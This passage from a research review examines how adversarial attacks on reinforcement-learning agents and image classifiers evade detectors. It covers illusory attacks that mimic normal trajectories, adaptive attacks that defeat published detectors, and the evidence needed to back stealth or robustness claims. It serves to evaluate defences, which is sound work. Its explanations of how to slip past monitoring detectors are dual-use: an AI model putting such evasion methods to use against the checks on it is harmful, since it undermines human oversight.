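| MinBest, 15/255 | 1.75 | 29.4 | Detected |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 0.82 | 30.8 | Undetected |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 1.34 | 29.0 | Detected |
| PA-AD with linked frames, 15/255 | 1.63 | 28.5 | Detected |
| Rotation by one degree | 0.80 | 27.2 | Undetected |
| Small shift of the image | 0.80 | 26.8 | Undetected |
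| SHIFT-O | 0.89 | 21.8 | Undetected |
| SHIFT-I | 0.84 | 10.6 | Undetected |

SHIFT did more damage to the protected agent than any other attack, and neither detector caught it. The large-budget attacks were easy to detect and did little damage. The results for MinBest, which lowers the probability of the agent's best action, are harder to explain. At 1/255, both detectors caught MinBest but missed SHIFT-O, even though MinBest's average distance was slightly smaller. A few large jumps between frames might account for this, but an average wouldn't show them.

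Comparing only consecutive frames is a weakness because rotating every frame by the same angle hardly changes the distance between neighbours. A perturbation that stays the same throughout a game would probably escape detection for the same reason.

The MAD rule also cannot catch a single altered frame, however strange it looks, because one frame affects only two distances. Two altered frames in a row affect exactly three. If the distances were normally distributed and independent, a clean distance would exceed the limit about once in 2,700 frames, and three in a row would almost never do so. The rule is so strict that an "undetected" verdict from it is weak evidence of stealth.

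The appendix gives one verdict per attack, with no false alarm rate, delay or number of episodes. It also doesn't specify the scale for CUSUM. The distances are around 0.001, so a drift of 1.5 makes sense only after rescaling, and another researcher would have to guess how to rescale them.

The detection test covers attacks on every frame, but SHIFT can also attack only a quarter of them. With SHIFT-O, this lowered an undefended Pong agent's return to −20.8. Switching between real and false frames might produce jumps that these detectors would flag. SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames between attacks to maintain the imaginary game, so fewer than three-quarters of the frames are real at an attack frequency of 0.25.

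### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, in *Illusory Attacks*, define stealth over the whole sequence of observations and actions, called a trajectory. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of the victim's trajectories in normal play, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under an attack $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack is the one that lowers the victim's return most while satisfying

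$$\text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits detectability instead of the size of the perturbation. AD3 also uses the KL divergence. An attack with zero KL divergence is a *perfect* illusory attack.

The definition limits every detector that sees only the trajectory, even one that adds up evidence over the whole episode. If such a detector raises false alarms in 1% of clean episodes, it could catch at most about 13% of attacked episodes at a divergence of 0.1, or about 3% at 0.01.

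A small example in the paper shows how an attack can have zero divergence. The victim starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and must choose the right action for that state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reverses the two frequencies, which a defender could eventually notice. A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The victim still sees A in 1/3 of episodes and B in 2/3. Its expected return falls from 1 to 1/6, compared with 0 under the detectable attack.

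The main experiments used four control tasks, none of them Atari games. The detector was PEDM with a CUSUM alarm, set to raise false alarms in 3% of clean episodes. The table compares illusory attacks with SA-MDP, an earlier learned attack with the same perturbation budget. Each cell gives the victim's return and the share of episodes with an alarm.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | $\epsilon$-illusory |
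|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500; 3.2% | 9; 100% | 11; 3.7% |
| Pendulum | −189; 3.2% | −1,387; 100% | −980; 3.6% |
| Hopper | 958; 2.8% | −762; 96% | −261; 1.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595; 3.1% | −1,644; 100% | −241; 0% |

The illusory attacks did serious damage but raised alarms about as rarely as normal play, or even less often. They had this advantage partly because they were adaptive, while SA-MDP was detector-blind. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted $\epsilon$ in each task to the detector's sensitivity. They also replaced the exact divergence, which is hard to compute, with a rough estimate based on how well each false observation followed from the one before.

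The HalfCheetah result shows that the attack wasn't truly undetectable. Each result covers about 1,000 episodes, so normal play would have produced about 31 alarms, but the attack produced none. The attacked episodes must have looked *too* normal, and a detector that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught them.

The study also tested ten graduate students who knew nothing about its purpose. They watched an introductory video of Pendulum or CartPole, then judged whether other short videos showed the same system. They marked 81% of the SA-MDP videos as suspicious, but only 32% of the illusory ones and 34% of the clean ones. With so few people and so many false alarms on clean videos, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between illusory and clean play.

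A perfect illusory attack on Pong is possible in principle, although the SHIFT paper argues that illusory attacks don't scale to images. That argument may hold for learned attacks, but an attacker could instead run a second copy of the game, send its screens to the agent and apply the agent's actions to both copies. The agent would see an ordinary game and never see the real one. No detector could catch this from the screens and actions alone, although the real score would reveal it immediately. The perturbation would far exceed any small budget, so an attack doesn't need a small norm to evade detection.

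### What to measure over an episode

Four measures describe how well a detector protects a whole game:

- **Probability of an alarm:** the share of attacked games in which the detector raises an alarm after the attack begins.
- **Delay:** the number of frames from the first altered frame to the alarm.
- **Return lost before the alarm:** the damage from frames altered before the detector reacts.
- **Clean games per false alarm:** 33 for a detector that raises a false alarm in 3% of clean games. The average length of a game should accompany this figure.

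The average delay can be misleading when the detector misses some attacks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model starts making things up, reports an average delay of 9 tokens for one detector at its strictest setting, but that average covers only the 19% of cases the detector caught. The paper therefore also gives a delay that counts each miss as the longest possible delay. Nasvytis and colleagues similarly count a miss as a delay of one full episode.

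To measure the return lost, a researcher can stop the attack when the alarm sounds, let the agent finish the game and compare its return with that of clean games. This includes delayed damage, such as a point lost because the ball was already on its way past the paddle. The detection-adjusted score in *Illusory Attacks* gives the attacker no credit for any episode with an alarm, even if the alarm came after the damage.

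Detectors with the same per-frame detection rate can perform very differently over a whole episode. Suppose an attack perturbs every frame of Pong, the detector flags 45% of the attacked frames, and one false alarm is allowed per 100,000 clean frames. With a per-frame false positive rate of 5%, the formula for the shortest possible delay gives about 17 frames, so the alarm would probably come before the agent lost a point. With a rate of 40%, the formula gives about 2,200 frames, which is longer than a 1,000-frame game.

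These measures require many complete games. If a detector raised no alarm in 300 clean games, its actual false alarm rate could still be about 1% per game. Attacks that switch on and off require separate tests. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a defender with an information advantage can detect such an attacker with high probability, but only as the observation time grows without limit.

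## What a low detection rate shows about evasion

He et al. take a low detection rate as a sign of "strong evasion capability". Drawing that conclusion from one detector's misses requires assuming that the detector works on the game, that a lower threshold would not have helped, that other detectors would also miss the attack, and that nobody could train a detector to recognise it. Each of these assumptions can be wrong, and most are easy to test.

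### From one detector to detection in general

If a detector's scores in Pong are no better than random, it flags the same share of frames whatever the attack. With a false positive rate of 3%, every attack will have a detection rate of about 3%, and a paper could present all of them as stealthy. Running an obvious attack as a control, as described earlier, would expose the problem.

FGSM partly serves as this control in the results of He and colleagues. In Pong, EPS-AD flagged 83% of FGSM's frames and 45% of AAT's. A detector with random scores would flag all nine attacks about equally often, so EPS-AD's scores carry some information. How much they carry depends on the false positive rate, which is missing. If clean and attacked scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detection rate of 83% would mean an AUROC of 0.99 at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 0.78 at 45%. In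 the second case, EPS-AD would be a poor detector in Pong and would flag AAT's frames no more often than clean ones.

A ROC curve shows whether a lower threshold would have caught the attack. An AUROC of 0.5 is not conclusive evidence of evasion, because attacked scores can be more spread out than clean ones without being higher on average. If the attacked scores had the same mean as the clean scores but three times the standard deviation, the AUROC would be 0.5. The detector would still catch 22% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, or 39% if it flagged unusually low scores as well as high ones.

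A defender can also run more than one detector. In Pong, EPS-AD flagged 45% of AAT's frames and Layer Regression flagged 35%. If both tests used the same frames, a combined detector that flags a frame whenever either one does would catch between 45% and 80% of them, depending on how much the two sets of flagged frames overlap. It would also raise more false alarms, so it would need its own threshold.

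A detector trained on the attack is a harder test of evasion. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on examples of their own attack, and both caught about 98% of new examples on handwritten digits. The same approach did badly on small colour photographs, where it had the 40% false positive rate mentioned earlier. The published rates don't show which of these results AAT would resemble. AAT takes 1.56 milliseconds to perturb a Pong frame, according to He and colleagues, so generating 10,000 training examples would take about 16 seconds. Training a detector on these examples and testing it on separate games would show whether AAT's frames are hard to recognise or just unfamiliar to detectors that weren't trained on them.

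### High rates against attackers who ignore the detector

A high detection rate can also be misread. Catching 99% of FGSM's perturbations wouldn't show that a detector is robust, because FGSM isn't designed to evade detection.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its trained weights, and attackers who knew everything. Even against the first kind of attacker, six detectors did significantly worse than their papers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector that caught 99% of simple perturbations caught 81% of the stronger ones, and only with a false positive rate of 28%.

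Attackers with full knowledge got past all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The most resistant one measured how much a network's output varied when random parts of the network were switched off. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with 60% of the perturbations still detected, and the detector would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. Their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. On the colour photographs it needed perturbations about five times as large as usual, but these were still too small to see.

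Another of the ten detectors worked on handwritten digits only because the border pixels in those images are almost always black and the attacks changed them. On colour photographs, it found no difference between clean and attacked images. Atari screens also have many constant pixels, especially in Pong. A detector that relies on them could do very well against attacks designed without regard to the detector, then fail against an attacker who knows what it checks.

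By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen of these defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Many of the original tests were described as adaptive but were poorly matched to the defence, for example because researchers had reused an attack designed for a different defence.

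The thirteen included the 2019 noise-based detector that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen later ran on Atari. The new attack reduced its published detection rate on small colour photographs from 71.4% to 0%, which is below its false positive rate. Another defence had been carefully tested against adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to hold. At a false positive rate of 5%, its robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that it either rejects or classifies correctly) fell from 30% to 11%.

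### Layer Regression and other recent detectors

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested Layer Regression against an attacker who knew how it worked. Its AUROC on a transformer classifier fell from about 0.99 to an average of 0.80, even though they randomly shuffled the detector's inputs as a countermeasure. If the detector's scores were normally distributed with equal spread for clean and attacked inputs, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate would fall from about 83% to 13%.

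The detector may be weaker than these results suggest. The AUROC was 0.78 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 0.81 at 128/255. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so a well-optimised attack should do at least as well with the larger budget. A budget of 128/255 is enough to turn any image uniform grey. The similar scores suggest that the attack did not use its budget well, and Mumcu and Yilmaz call for more research on adaptive attacks.

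Mumcu and Yilmaz also tested Layer Regression against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the detector's average AUROC was 0.98. AutoAttack uses no knowledge of the detector, but some papers describe it as adaptive, and they cite the EPS-AD paper as an example. Readers who see the word "adaptive" therefore need to check what the attack was adapted to.

Tests with an informed attacker are now common for image detectors. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses such tests for its final evaluation. *USAD* (2026), which describes a statistical detector, gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector.

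Training a detector against adaptive attacks helps, but only up to a point. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network to check a classifier's answers, using attacks aimed at both networks. They then tested it on three sets of images with 1,000 successful attacks at a time:

| Images | Attack limit | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Attacks that got through |
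|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.79 | 22% | 57% |
| SVHN | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.81 | 25% | 57% |
| STL-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.80 | 29% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 3.0 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 96% |
| SVHN | L2, 3.0 | 0.72 | 1.6% | 95% |
| STL-10 | L2, 3.0 | 0.88 | 47% | 38% |

The last column uses the detector's normal threshold, which flags about 5% of clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detector only on L-infinity attacks, and it performed about as well against two L-infinity attacks left out of training as against those it was trained on. Against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, its detection rate at 1% false positives was barely above chance.

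The better L2 result on STL-10 may be due to its larger images. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, which have 3,072 values, and 5.2 for STL-10 images, which have 27,648 at full size. An L2 limit of 3.0 is therefore much looser than a limit of 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but tighter on STL-10.

A detector can also be useful without stopping every attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for attackers who probe a classifier with many similar queries. An adaptive attack got past it only by adding substantial noise, which the paper argues defeats the attack's purpose. Supporting that argument requires measuring the size of the perturbation, since the fivefold increase in Carlini and Wagner's test was still invisible.

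Adaptive tests on Atari are rarer. In Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's test, an attack that used knowledge of the curvature detector cut its detection rate by almost half in Seaquest but by much less in Pong. AAT uses no knowledge of the detectors, yet it did fairly well against two of them. This makes its low detection rates more interesting in one respect, because an attack tailored to a detector may exploit a flaw found only in that detector.

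### Robust detection and robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that detecting an altered image is nearly as hard as working out what the original showed, if there is no limit on computation.

Take a classifier that can either label an image or reject it as suspicious. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ around a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never needs to reject an attacked image:

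1. Run the original classifier on the received image $z$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $z$, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The new classifier is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. To see why, suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $z$, a distance of at most $\epsilon/2$. If the original classifier accepts $z$, the label is correct, because $z$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $z$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and the classifier accepts $x$. The search might find a different image $z'$ first, but

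$$d(x, z') \le d(x, z) + d(z, z') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so the label of $z'$ is also correct.

The reverse also holds. If a classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector can use it to reject any image that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts an attacked image up to $\epsilon$ from the original image $x$, the midpoint between them must have the same label as the attacked image. The midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is robust, so both labels are correct.

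The result gives a way to check claims about detectors. One paper's results implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L2 perturbations of up to 2.9. By the theorem, a classifier with 75% robust accuracy up to 1.45 would then have to exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. One paper did use adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, but no detector could be robust at the budget it claimed, which was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

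The theorem's weakness is step 2, which for an Atari observation would mean searching a region with 28,224 dimensions. An exhaustive search of that region is impractical, so a fast, robust detector could exist even if nobody can build a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr leaves the question open but argues that this is unlikely, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data.

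For an agent, the "correct label" can be the action the policy would take on the clean observation. A detector that caught every action-changing perturbation up to an L2 norm of 1.5 would then imply that a slow but robust policy exists, one whose actions stay the same under any perturbation up to 0.75. Robust policies are hard to build. In He and colleagues' tests, AAT lowered a DQN agent's return in Pong from 17.9 to −10.2 even after adversarial training, which includes attacked observations in the training data. A claim of near-perfect detection on Atari therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have built a robust policy.

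### Checking that the attack was strong enough

A failed adaptive attack can mean that the detector is robust or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two by giving the attack a problem that they know has a solution:

1. Take a clean image and generate random images around it, some well within the perturbation budget and some exactly at its limit.
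2. Keep the network's inner layers, but train a new final layer to separate the two groups. The images at the limit now count as successful attacks, so at least one successful attack exists within the budget.
3. Run the original attack on this modified network. If it finds no successful perturbation, it is too weak to show that the real network is robust.
4. Repeat for many images, and compare the success rate with that of random guessing to make sure the test isn't too easy.

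When a defense includes a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted solutions are images that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the modified problem. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector flags, and the attack has to find one of them.

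Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, three of them detectors, and required a success rate of at least 95% to pass. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. The paper on one detector had used an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack scored 99% and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

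Passing the test does not prove that an attack is strong. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the researchers had given a sound attack the wrong labels and the other because the modified problem was too easy. The test is simplest when the network's final layer is linear, as it is in a DQN. It should therefore carry over to Atari without much difficulty, although nobody appears to have tried it on the detectors discussed here.

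Tramèr and colleagues point out that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, it is probably badly designed.

### Evading people

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and four perturbed with L-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People mostly missed the smallest perturbations, but they spotted a majority of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

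Software can detect attacks with small perturbation budgets much better than people can. EPS-AD had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on photographs at a budget of 1/255, where people noticed very little. A detector can therefore catch attacks that people can't see. It might also miss a fake but realistic object in a game, even though a player notices it at once.

The participants knew that some images were altered and had seen examples, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice less. But faint noise may be easier to see on Pong's flat background than on a bird's feathers. AAT's budget, if spread evenly, is about 2.3 grey levels per pixel. That is between the second and third perturbation levels in the study, but the study's images are too different from Atari frames to tell us whether people would notice it. Besides the mean squared error, He and colleagues used SSIM, a formula that estimates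 how similar two images look. A better test would show people short clips of clean and attacked games at normal speed.

Whether a person would notice an attack also depends on what they can see. If the attacker changes only the network's input, someone watching the game sees the ordinary screen and cannot notice the perturbation, however large it is. They would probably notice, though, that a normally unbeatable Pong agent was losing 15–0.

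### The case for detector-blind tests

Detector-blind tests take little work, because a researcher can generate the attacked frames once and run any number of detectors on them. This also makes detectors easier to compare, since each is tested on the same frames. Adaptive attacks need separate work for each detector, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this work. One detector may then look better than another only because the researchers found a weaker attack on it.

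Standard attacks are also realistic when the attacker does not know that a detector exists, so an operator who keeps the detector secret might reasonably care most about how well it detects them.

However, a detector may not stay secret. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the detector, because code is often public and attackers can infer or steal what is not. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. The code for EPS-AD and Layer Regression is public, so an operator who used either could hide only the trained weights and the threshold. Hiding the weights gave little protection to one of the detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study. Attackers who trained their own copy on different data succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than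 they needed against an unprotected network.

We can rule out a detector that fails a blind test without running an adaptive test, since an attacker who knows about the detector can always use the blind attack. Passing only shows that the detector is worth testing further. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend blind tests as a sanity check and suggest putting the results in an appendix.

For a paper about a new attack, a blind test is a reasonable starting point, because it shows how the attack fares against existing detectors. Broader claims need more evidence:

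| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This detector, as configured, misses the attack | Detection rate and false positive rate at the same threshold, with intervals |
| The attack is stealthy and the detector isn't broken | A high detection rate for an obvious attack on the same game, at the same threshold |
| No other threshold would help | A full ROC curve close to chance, including a check for unusually low scores |
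| Existing detectors miss the attack | Low rates from several detectors that work in different ways and each catch the obvious attack |
| The attack is hard to learn to detect | Low rates from detectors trained on the attack and tested on separate games |
| The attack goes unnoticed for a whole game | Few alarms from a detector that combines evidence across frames |
| No detector could catch the attack | A proven limit on the difference between attacked and normal play |
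| The detector is robust | Good results against adaptive attacks under several norms, with evidence that those attacks were strong |
| People don't notice the attack | A study with clean examples, using the images or clips that people would actually see |
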